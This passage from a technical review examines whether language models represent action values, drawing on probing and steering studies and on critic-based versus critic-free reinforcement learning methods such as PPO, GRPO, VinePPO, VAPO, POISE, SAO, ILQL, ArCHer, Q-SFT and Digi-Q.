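*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) infers a model's capabilities from its performance on subtasks, then measures how far the model uses them in the full task. Both measurements come from the model's own behaviour, so neither has the advantage of a separately trained probe. But a model that fails to use a capability may lack the value estimates it needs to decide when to use it, so this method can't show whether the model represented the better action.

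### Wrong maps and useless keys

An agent can also choose a bad move because its map of the environment is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on fully visible grids. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7×7 grids and 79% on 15×15 grids.

A small non-linear probe, trained to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore have planned sensibly using an imprecise internal map.

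That percentage is hard to interpret without a chance level. On grids with few walls, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a move that is wrong on the real map has a fair chance of being right on any distorted map. The model's moves also matched the real map better than the reconstructed one (87% against 83% on average), so the probe probably introduced some of the errors in the reconstruction.

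Errors in the model's map of the grid are a less likely explanation for the result of Luo and colleagues. Their linear probes recovered the entire grid correctly in 72–80% of cases and, where they report accuracy per square, 96–98% of squares. But their grids were small, and their prompts listed the obstacles by coordinates. On the larger grids, probes for the distance to the goal were off by about three steps on average. The same model may represent values precisely on a small grid and only roughly on a large one.

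Arghal and colleagues also found a case where a habit seems to interfere with reaching the goal. They placed a key on some grids that had no door. GPT-OSS picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A model could represent the shortest route correctly and still choose a worse move because of an association like this.

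### Steering with natural differences

If a model represents the right values but doesn't use them enough, strengthening them should improve its choices. Luo and colleagues first tested this by shifting the model's activations along the direction their probe reads, just enough to raise the probe's value for the better action by a chosen amount. This had little effect on the model's choices. Larger shifts worked at some layers, but not consistently.

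Suppose, for example, that whenever the value of Right rises by 1, one activation rises by 1 and a noisier one rises by about 3. The probe will rely mainly on the first activation because it is more reliable, so steering along the probe's direction will mainly change that activation. If later layers use the second one instead, steering will raise the probe's estimate of Right's value but hardly change the model's choice.

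Their alternative, Natural Value Transport (NVT), learns how activations change when values change. The researchers collected pairs of cases with a known difference in value, Δv, and a measured difference in activations, Δh. They then found the matrix B that minimises

Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + λ‖B‖²

where the second term keeps B small. To change the values by δv, they add a multiple of Bδv to the activations. In the example, NVT would raise the two activations by 1 and 3.

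For the grid, each pair was two prompts that differed only in whether one square was free or an obstacle. The value differences came from the probe's predictions. For the shop, each pair was two products on the same page, and the value differences came from the 40 continuations.

NVT shifted preferences towards the action that the probe favoured, most consistently in the later layers. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, and neither did a version of NVT with the learned relationship scrambled, so the direction of the change matters.

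But NVT may not act on values alone. In the grid, its training pairs also differ in where the obstacles are, so adding the learned pattern could make the model represent its preferred path as blocked. The model would then choose a better move because its map had changed, and the improvement would not show that it compares values. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may alter more than value information.

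They then used the two methods together. At each decision, the probe picked an action and NVT pushed the model towards it.

| Task and model | Result without steering | Result with steering | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 0.30 | 24.2% |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 16.9% |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 37.3% |
| Shop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
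| Shop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| Shop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

Every result improved with steering, but the grid test used only 100 maps, so the gains of 6 and 9 points could be due to chance. The probe almost always identified the best move, yet the smaller Qwen model still failed on 70 of the maps, so steering helped the model use only a small part of the information that the probe could decode.

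The cause of the grid gains is also uncertain. When the steered agent tried to move into a known obstacle or off the grid, the researchers replaced the move with the highest-scoring legal one. They do not say whether they did the same in the unsteered runs. They report no invalid moves in those runs, but in the grid that count includes only answers the program couldn't read as a direction, so it doesn't show whether illegal moves were replaced. The unsteered success rates are close to those in the earlier behavioural test, which is consistent with either possibility. If only the steered agents got this help, it may explain some of their extra successes.

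The outcome test also lacks a comparison with random steering. Steering reduced the share of runs with a loop from 85% to 64% for the smaller Qwen model, but almost any disturbance may help an agent that is stuck in a loop. Although random changes had little consistent effect on preferences between two actions, they could still occasionally get an agent out of a loop.

Arghal and colleagues tried to change GPT-OSS's choices by swapping in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Swapping one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but swapping every layer at once always did, so the information that guides the choice seems to be spread across layers. NVT changed some of the model's choices by intervening on a single layer, but it multiplied the learned pattern by 4, whereas swapping doesn't enlarge the differences between activations.

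### Success signals at each step

Action values compare the options at one moment. An agent might also track how well the whole task is going. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of this in Llama 2 7B after training it to imitate expert solutions in two text-based worlds. The agent carries out simple experiments in ScienceWorld and household tasks in ALFWorld.

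After each step, the researchers sampled several continuations from the agent and averaged the final rewards to estimate V(s) under the agent's own policy. They used these averages to label steps as succeeding or failing, with a statistical method designed to limit each kind of labelling error to 10%. They then trained linear probes to distinguish the two. The probes' accuracy was 83–100% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, 50–100% on unfamiliar ones and 60–95% in ALFWorld.

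Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each is a rough estimate based on about 20 examples. The probes were most accurate at step 2, reaching 100% in ScienceWorld and 95% in ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, the agent's first step is always to reply "OK", so by step 2 it has done almost nothing that could succeed or fail. The probes may have been detecting which tasks were easy. Bulut avoided this by comparing attempts at the same problem.

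Kaur and colleagues also steered the agent towards the "success" direction at step 3 in ScienceWorld, which improved accuracy by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% from further training on preferred attempts. One would expect a small gain from steering if the direction represents how well the task is going but not which action would help.

### Beliefs and choices in games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) splits the decision into an estimate of the situation and a choice based on it. In the paper's simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B over several rounds. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model must infer from earlier rounds, and the prompt lists all the payoffs.

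Suppose A yields 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B yields 4 and 5 respectively. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and B is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3, so the model should choose A. The opponent doesn't react to the model's choices, so these values depend only on the next payoff. The game therefore tests whether a model chooses the action it represents as better, but not whether it estimates delayed rewards.

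The researchers trained a linear probe to read the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations, then calculated the best action from those probabilities. Taking that action would have earned more than the model's own policy in about 95% of games. That figure may overstate the gap, because even a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would earn slightly less than one that always chose it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the improvement over random choice possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

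A linear predictor trained directly on the game's history and payoffs estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because the task amounts to counting past moves. The researchers' program then multiplied the probe's probabilities by the payoffs, so the model may have had a good estimate of the opponent's strategy without ever computing which action was worth more.

Sobotka and colleagues also found the gap when they used the models' stated estimates instead of the probe's. This is stronger evidence because the probe's training can't explain a mismatch between a model's stated estimates and its actions. One cause seems to be a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but much less when it was labeled B. The bias toward A remained even when the researchers listed B first.

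Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently raise payoffs. Steering along the probe's direction in these games moved the models' choices in the intended direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. So making a belief more accessible helps only some of the time.

Models can also choose well when a probe decodes the relevant information poorly. In another version of the game, the opponent was one of two types, and the researchers made the type progressively harder to infer. Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the condition where the probe identified the type least accurately. It may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without representing the type.

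The gap is smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model. Acting on its stated beliefs would have improved its payoffs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of games with a third action. Models may still choose worse actions in longer tasks. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of their grids, GPT-5.1-Thinking also retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. OpenAI does not give outside researchers access to that model's activations, so the team could not check whether it represented the better move.

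## Training language models with and without a critic

Developers who want value estimates can train a critic to produce them while the language model learns from rewards. This was once standard practice. Many developers gave it up after 2024, and some have since gone back to it. Their results are evidence about how hard values are to learn for text and how much they help. The results are weaker evidence about whether the language model itself learns values, because the finished model runs without the critic.

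### How a critic assigns credit

The standard method with a critic is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The critic estimates the value of the text after every token. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, modified to output a single number instead of token probabilities. Training reduces the squared difference between its estimates and the return.

PPO gives each token a credit, which is an estimate of its advantage, by generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

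Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the TD error at token t, γ is again usually 1, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later TD errors count. At λ = 0, a token's credit is the change in value from before it to after it. At λ = 1, the values in between cancel, and the credit is the final return minus V(sₜ). A low λ makes the credit depend on the critic, whose errors distort it, while a high λ makes it depend on the outcome, which is noisy because it also reflects everything the model wrote afterwards.

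Suppose a model answers a maths problem in three steps and gets it wrong. The critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step, 0.8 before the second and 0.2 before the third, and the final reward is 0. At λ = 0, the steps get credits of +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. The first step raised the estimated chance of success, and the second lowered it the most. The credits add up to −0.5, which is the reward minus the starting value.

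PPO makes tokens with positive credit more probable and tokens with negative credit less probable. To keep any one update small, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token with positive credit gains nothing more once it is 20% more probable than before.

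### Replacing the critic with an average

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model answers the same problem several times, and the credit for each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in a failed answer gets a credit of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

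| Credit for the failed answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 0 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| PPO, λ = 0.95 | −0.45 | −0.79 | −0.2 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| GRPO, before scaling | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In this answer, GRPO penalises the good first step as much as the bad second one, but it does not do so on average over many answers. If the critic's estimates are right, 80% of the answers that begin with this first step succeed. With a group average of about 0.5, GRPO gives the step +0.5 in the answers that succeed and −0.5 in those that fail, for an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, which is the credit an accurate critic would give it. A model can therefore learn to favour the step without a critic, but it may need more attempts because the credit in each one is noisier.

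The table also shows that a critic does not guarantee sensible credit for the steps within a single attempt. At λ = 0.95, a common setting, PPO penalises the first step almost as much as GRPO does.

### Why developers dropped critics

A critic as large as the language model roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and it adds computation because it has to process every answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic at 112 GB, including the data its optimiser stores.

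They also found that critics could estimate values poorly. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on competition problems and compared the critic's estimate at each reasoning step with the average outcome of 256 continuations, which they used as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that average. Accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that had almost no chance of success, and its errors were larger at later steps. The researchers suspect that it memorised typical openings, which resemble each other more than later steps do.

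The critic was even worse at comparing steps, which credit assignment depends on. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked which one the critic valued most. For most of training, it picked the best step about as often as random guessing would.

The usual check on a critic would have missed this problem. Explained variance is

1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

where R is the return. The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates good training. But as with the AUCs that Bulut examined, knowing only how hard each problem is can be enough. If the model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, that knowledge alone gives an explained variance of 0.81.

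The ranking test is hard, though. Most reasoning steps barely changed the model's chance of success, so the best of five may have been only slightly better than the others. Even with 256 continuations, each "true" value has a standard error of up to 0.03.

Kazemnejad and colleagues' alternative, VinePPO, also has no critic. It returns to each step of an answer, has the model finish the solution nine times from there, and uses the average reward as the value. These estimates were correct 70–90% of the time, partly because most partial solutions must have been nearly certain to succeed or fail. An average of nine rewards is a multiple of 1/9, so when the true value is 0.5, the estimate is off by at least 0.056, which is too much to count as correct.

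VinePPO and PPO differed only in their value estimates, and VinePPO reached higher accuracy on both competition and grade-school problems. It also beat GRPO. This is good evidence that accurate values for individual steps improve training. VinePPO's updates took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model, and a third of the time for the smaller one.

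The computation required grows with the length of the answer, however. At nine continuations per step, a solution with 100 steps needs 900 extra continuations, each of which may be long. A critic needs only one pass over the solution, so researchers still had a reason to fix the critic.

### Two faults in the critic's training

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied why PPO failed on problems that require long reasoning. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. With ordinary PPO, the model's answers became much shorter and it solved 5.6% of the problems, compared with 35.8% with GRPO.

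They traced the first fault to the common shortcut of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give incomplete ones lower scores. As a critic, its estimates therefore rise as the answer gets longer, whether or not the reasoning is good, and every token seems to improve the answer. GAE adds up these false gains, so the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. The language model learned to favour its early tokens and cut its reasoning short.

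The second fault came from using λ = 0.95 to train the critic as well as the policy. The weight of the final reward then shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end of the answer, leaving 0.6% after 100 tokens. At the start of a long answer, the critic was therefore learning almost entirely from its own later estimates, which were unreliable.

The repaired method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy. It then sets λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learns from full returns, and keeps a lower λ for the policy. This raised the AIME score to 41.9%. With the length limit doubled to about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods scored about the same.

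They also varied the policy's λ while leaving the critic's at 1.

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

At λ = 1, PPO uses the critic only as a baseline when calculating the policy's credit, and what happens after a token counts only through the final reward. At λ = 0.99, the credit also depends on the critic's estimates for later tokens. The 12-point difference suggests that those estimates were useful. This method trains the critic without bootstrapping and uses bootstrapping only to calculate the policy's credit.

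Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added further changes. One of them adapts the policy's λ to the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × length)

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The weights on the TD errors add up to about 5% of the answer's length, so a token's credit depends mainly on how the value changes over about the next 5% of the answer.

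| Training of the same 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported it | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved version of GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs for critic and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adapting λ to length | 45 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |

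The critic needs this careful training, since VAPO did far worse without it than the methods that have no critic. The critic does not explain all of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without that its lead falls to 4 points. VAPO still samples 16 answers per problem, so it needs compute for both a critic and a group of answers.

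### One credit for a whole episode

A maths answer is a single piece of text, but an agent acts many times and sees the result of each action. In August 2025, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein extended GRPO to tasks with many actions, without adding a critic, in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*. Their method, MS-GRPO, runs a group of episodes from the same starting state and adds up the rewards in each one. It compares each total with the group's average and gives the resulting credit to every token the agent wrote in that episode. They chose this approach partly to save memory.

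Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two games. In one of them, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The trained model averaged 0.57, while an untrained model with 72 billion parameters averaged 0.38. The method can therefore teach a small model to act for a reward several moves away.

In Snake, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 3 if it crashes. Eight training runs of the language model varied widely, with an average score of −1.49 and a best of 0.45. A deep Q-network, which learns action values by TD learning, scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues suggest that imprecise credit and too little exploration contributed to the inconsistent results. The Q-network differs from the language model in almost every other way, so the gap between their scores can't measure the benefit of learning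 values.

Another version of Snake resembles the test in which B's payoff suddenly drops. Its prompt included a new rule that eating an apple loses a point. The best agent trained on ordinary Snake did considerably worse here than the original model. An agent that worked out values from the rewards in the prompt would have avoided the apples. This one had apparently learned to seek them and kept doing so despite the new rule.

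### A baseline from the model's own activations

Groups have another cost, which is that they limit the variety of problems in each update. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, showed that if the model writes N answers in total and m answers per problem, the variance of the update is

(W + m × B) / N

where W is the variation among answers to the same problem and B is the variation among problems. Eight answers per problem make the second term four times as large as two answers do. But an average of two rewards is a poor baseline.

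Their method, POISE, gets a better baseline from a linear probe on the language model's activations. The probe predicts the model's success rate on a problem from the average activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, together with measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. POISE continually updates the probe as the model changes during training. Xu and colleagues also used probes on activations to find value neurons, but POISE uses the probe's prediction in training.

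A baseline can bias the update if it depends on the answer being scored. In the extreme case, a probe that classified every answer correctly would predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for the others, so the reward minus the baseline would always be 0 and the model would learn nothing.

To avoid this, POISE samples two answers to each problem and swaps their baselines. If g₁ and g₂ are the probe's predictions from the first and second answers, the credits are

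A₁ = R₁ − g₂ and A₂ = R₂ − g₁

Suppose the first answer is correct, the second is wrong, and the probe predicts 0.6 from the first and 0.4 from the second. Subtracting each prediction from the other answer's reward gives credits of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. Subtracting each prediction from its own answer's reward would give only +0.4 and −0.4, because the predictions already partly reflect which answer is correct. The two answers are independent given the problem, so a baseline from one can't bias the credit of the other.

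Choi and colleagues trained two models on problems from six fields, including maths, code and science. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks. RLOO uses the other answer's reward as the baseline, so comparing it with POISE isolates the effect of the probe.

| Training method | Answers per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
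| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The probe's contribution is therefore about 1.6 points on each model. The gain is modest, but the probe costs very little to run.

In a separate experiment on maths problems, POISE scored 50.1 and PPO with a full-size critic scored 49.3. Without the swap, and with one answer per problem, POISE's score fell to 40.7. A version that read only the prompt scored 47.5. POISE also scored higher on average than PPO with a critic across the six fields, for both models.

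The probe's predictions were often more accurate than those of a separately trained critic as large as the model. The comparison was uneven, because the probe saw a complete answer to the problem and the critic did not.

POISE estimates one value per prompt, not one per step. In the failed answer above, it would give all three steps the same credit, as GRPO does, so it couldn't identify the second step as the mistake. The paper's title is therefore a slight overstatement, since a PPO critic is supposed to identify such mistakes. The result still strengthens the evidence that a model's activations carry information about its chance of success and that this information stays readable throughout training, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes.

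The maths experiment also shows that using a critic does not always improve results. PPO, which estimated a value for every token, did slightly worse than a method with one value per problem. Either the per-token values were too inaccurate to help, or other differences between the methods outweighed their benefit.

### Z.ai's return to a critic

The Chinese developer Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO but used PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the change to the length of tasks such as deep research and complex debugging. Z.ai divided each attempt into pieces whose rewards were hard to average. The pieces can begin in quite different situations, so their average reward may not be a fair baseline for any of them. A critic can estimate a value for each situation separately.

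*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that Z.ai used in this training, and gives two further reasons to avoid using groups of attempts. A group is not ready for training until its slowest attempt has finished, and by then the model may have changed so much that the earlier attempts are out of date. Some environments also allow only one attempt at each task, so groups are impossible there.

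SAO makes one attempt per task and relies on the critic for the baseline. To keep the critic accurate, SAO trains it on much more data beforehand and updates it twice for each policy update. SAO also freezes the critic's attention layers, which were the main source of instability.

Agents pose an extra problem because their text alternates between actions and observations, such as the output of a program. The model doesn't write the observations, so it should get no credit for them. SAO skips them. For the last token of an action, the TD error is

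δ = r + γV(start of the next action) − V(end of this action)

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, far smaller than GLM-5.2. BeyondAIME contains harder competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software issues.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with SAO's clipping rule | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
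| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |
| SAO, one critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% | – |
| One attempt, average of recent rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% | – |

With only one critic update, SAO lost its lead on BeyondAIME, so its advantage over GRPO depends on how well the critic keeps up with the policy. The last row shows that single attempts work badly with a crude baseline, but not that values for individual steps are necessary, because a good estimate for each prompt might also have closed the gap.

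In another, more direct comparison, finer value estimates seem to have helped, unlike in the comparison between POISE and PPO. After 400 training steps, SAO with a value for every token scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, while two versions with one value for each of the agent's turns scored 85.8% and 87.3%.

SAO also relies less on its critic than VAPO does. Its λ is 1 − 1/(1.5 × length), so the final reward keeps about half its weight at the first token. With VAPO's formula, it keeps about two billionths. The outcome therefore directly influences the credit for every token in SAO, and errors in the critic's later estimates matter less.

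GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 62.0 for GLM-5.1, according to Z.ai's software page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. Z.ai also changed the architecture and extended the context to a million tokens, so nobody can tell from these scores how much the critic contributed. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, used the same base model and improved only through further training. Group-relative comparisons may still be useful too. *Li²SAO* (2026) builds on SAO by combining them with a critic, and tests the result on coding tasks of up to 300 turns.

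### Knowing early that an attempt is failing

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever gave a more ambitious reason for using value functions, which is that a model could learn from them before it proposes a solution. With the usual methods, a model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution, and it learns nothing until a checker grades it. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model might spend a thousand steps on one approach and conclude that it is unpromising. With a value function, it could learn at that point not to choose the approach next time.

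Patel replied with an objection from DeepSeek's R1 paper that there are so many possible partial solutions that a network may be unable to learn the value of each. A programmer may also pursue a wrong idea, go back and still succeed, so a mistake does not always mean a low value. Sutskever thought this showed too little faith in deep learning, but he accepted that a model can learn the same things more slowly without a value function. That fits the example of the failed answer, where GRPO's credit for the first step was right on average but wrong in the single attempt.

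The VinePPO experiments support DeepSeek's objection, because their critic could barely distinguish good steps from bad ones. VC-PPO and VAPO support Sutskever's view, because their critics became useful after researchers corrected specific faults in their training. But neither project repeated the test with five possible next steps, so it is unclear whether the repaired critics can rank steps or are just better baselines. A full-size critic also still requires extra memory and compute. POISE avoids this, but it estimates only one value per prompt, so it can't detect when an attempt starts to fail.

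These methods all wait for an attempt to end before they train on it, and the critics in VC-PPO, VAPO and SAO learn from final outcomes, so none of them does what Sutskever described. A direct test would stop an attempt when the critic's estimate fell sharply, train the model to make the steps that led there less likely, and start again. If Sutskever is right, the model should learn more from the same amount of computation than one that finishes every attempt. But if the critic is often wrong, the model will learn to avoid approaches that would have worked.

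## Language agents with a learned action-value model

An action-value model can score actions that an agent hasn't taken yet, while the critics used in training score what a model has already written. This lets an agent compare several replies or clicks before choosing one, or learn from old records without repeating the attempts. Designers trained the agents in this section to estimate these values. The results show how much the estimates improve decisions over many turns, and how much pretraining already contributes.

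### Values for tokens

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced ILQL, a method that learns from a fixed log of dialogues. One copy of GPT-2 learns to imitate the log. Another copy gets new output heads that estimate the action value Q of every possible next token and the state value V of the text so far.

Q learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, using V at the next state. V learns by reducing its squared difference from the Q of each logged token. This squared difference is multiplied by w when Q is higher than V and by 1 − w when Q is lower. If half the logged tokens in a state have a Q of 0 and half have a Q of 10, V settles at 5 when w is 0.5 and at 9 when w is 0.9. A high w therefore brings V close to the value of the best logged token, and the update uses only logged tokens.

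When the agent generates text, it multiplies each token's probability under the imitation model by exp(k(Q − V)), where Q − V is the token's advantage and k sets the influence of the values. It then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and advantages of −1 and 1, their new probabilities at k = 1 are 0.35 and 0.65.

In the main test, the agent asked another program questions about an image and lost a point for every turn until the image was identified from the dialogue. In a second version, it also lost 2 points whenever the other program answered "yes" or "no". A third version extended this penalty to other uninformative answers. The agent therefore had to judge each question by the reply it was likely to get.

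| Method | Original reward | Penalty for yes/no answers | Penalty for uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Values of the logged behaviour | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Imitating the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitating all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

Learned values helped a lot when the reward changed, but not with the original reward, for which the logged dialogues were already close to optimal. Most of the gain came from using learned values at all, since the simpler method in the second row did almost as well as ILQL when the reward included the yes/no penalty. A Decision Transformer scored −6.70 with that same reward.

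The simpler method assumes that the agent will continue as the speakers in the log did. Suppose all logged reviews that begin "The movie was" score 5, while nine in ten that begin "The movie wasn't" score 0 and the tenth scores 10. The simpler method values the two openings at 5 and 1, so it chooses the first. ILQL's value for the second opening approaches 10 as w approaches 1, because the agent can choose the good continuation later. Snell and colleagues built a log with this structure for the word game Wordle, and the two methods favored different routes. The distinction matters less in easier tasks, such as writing Reddit comments that a toxicity filter would accept, where both methods got perfect scores.

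### Values for whole utterances

ILQL has to pass a late reward back through every token. On one task it took more than 10 days to converge, while imitating the best attempts took less than a day. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of steps by estimating Q for whole utterances. In a conversation with 20 questions of 50 tokens each, a reward passes back through 20 steps instead of 1,000.

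ArCHer's critic learns by TD from all the attempts collected so far. A separate language model learns token by token with a policy gradient method, and its reward at the end of each utterance is the critic's estimate of that utterance's advantage. Zhou and colleagues proved that their bound on the squared error in advantages is smaller for an utterance critic than for a token critic by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens per utterance. At L = 64 and γ = 0.95, that is a factor of 7.6. The bounds describe worst cases, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

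In Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for each question until it guesses the hidden word, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. PPO usually learns a value function too, so this difference does not measure the benefit of having one. PPO discards its attempts after each update, whereas ArCHer's action values let it keep learning from old ones.

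An earlier method, CHAI, also had an utterance critic, but used it only to pick the best of five utterances from a frozen language model. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first, then often levelled off at a lower score. Picking among samples can't help much if the model rarely proposes a good utterance, whereas training the model with the critic changes what it proposes.

### Turning token probabilities into values

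ILQL and ArCHer both add value heads with random initial weights, so the value estimates make no direct use of the probabilities learned in pretraining. *Q-SFT* trains those probabilities to become value estimates. It starts from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where each logged token has a weight of 1 in the loss, and replaces that weight with

r + γ × maxₐ′ p(a′|s′) / π_log(a′|s′)

Here p is the model's probability after this training, and π_log is the probability under a model that imitates the log. The rest of the weight is spread evenly over the other tokens. Rewards are scaled so that no return exceeds 1.

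If a token appears 40% of the time in some state in the log and its target weight is 0.5, training gives it a probability of about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The formula divides this by 0.4 to recover the value of 0.5. The paper proves that p lies between Q × π_log and Q, except for actions with negligible values.

Any language model's probabilities can be read as Q-values for some reward, but here the researchers choose the reward first and then train the probabilities to match it. The agent still needs the imitation model to act, because it multiplies that model's probabilities by exp(k × p).

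On the shopping task WebShop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, an offline version of ArCHer 0.57 and imitation 0.55. The test had only 100 instructions, so these gaps are uncertain. Across six kinds of household task in ALFWorld, Q-SFT succeeded 22% of the time on average, imitation 14% and ILQL 10%. Learning an explicit value function, as ILQL does, can therefore make an agent worse than plain imitation.

The paper attributes Q-SFT's lead over ILQL to better use of pretraining. This fits the finding that the lead grew with the size of the pretrained model when both methods were trained on only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data. But Q-SFT also beat ILQL at chess, 0.15 to 0.09, where both started from random weights, so the form of the loss must also have contributed unless that difference was due to chance.

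### Phone control from a fixed log

In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate an Android phone by tapping and typing. They used two logs of 1,000 to 1,300 attempts, one of online shopping and one of general tasks, and collected no new attempts during training. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

The method has three stages:

1. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text learns to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen.
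2. The researchers freeze this model and use TD learning to train a small network that estimates Q from its activations.
3. For each logged screen, they take 16 candidate actions from a policy that imitates the log. The final policy learns to copy the candidate with the highest Q, provided its advantage is positive.

Digi-Q completed 58.0% of the shopping test tasks and 71.2% of the general ones. DigiRL, an earlier method that learns state values from full returns, completed 47.6% and 59.0% when trained on logs alone. Imitating successful attempts gave 43.8% and 54.5%. The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time on the shopping tasks.

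| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.0% |
| Q learned from full returns instead of TD | 37.5% |
| Features from older image and text models | 47.6% |
| First stage left out | 31.9% |
| Same Q, policy gradient on logged actions | 37.5% |
| Same Q, weighted imitation of logged actions | 19.4% |
| Policy that produced the log | 25.0% |

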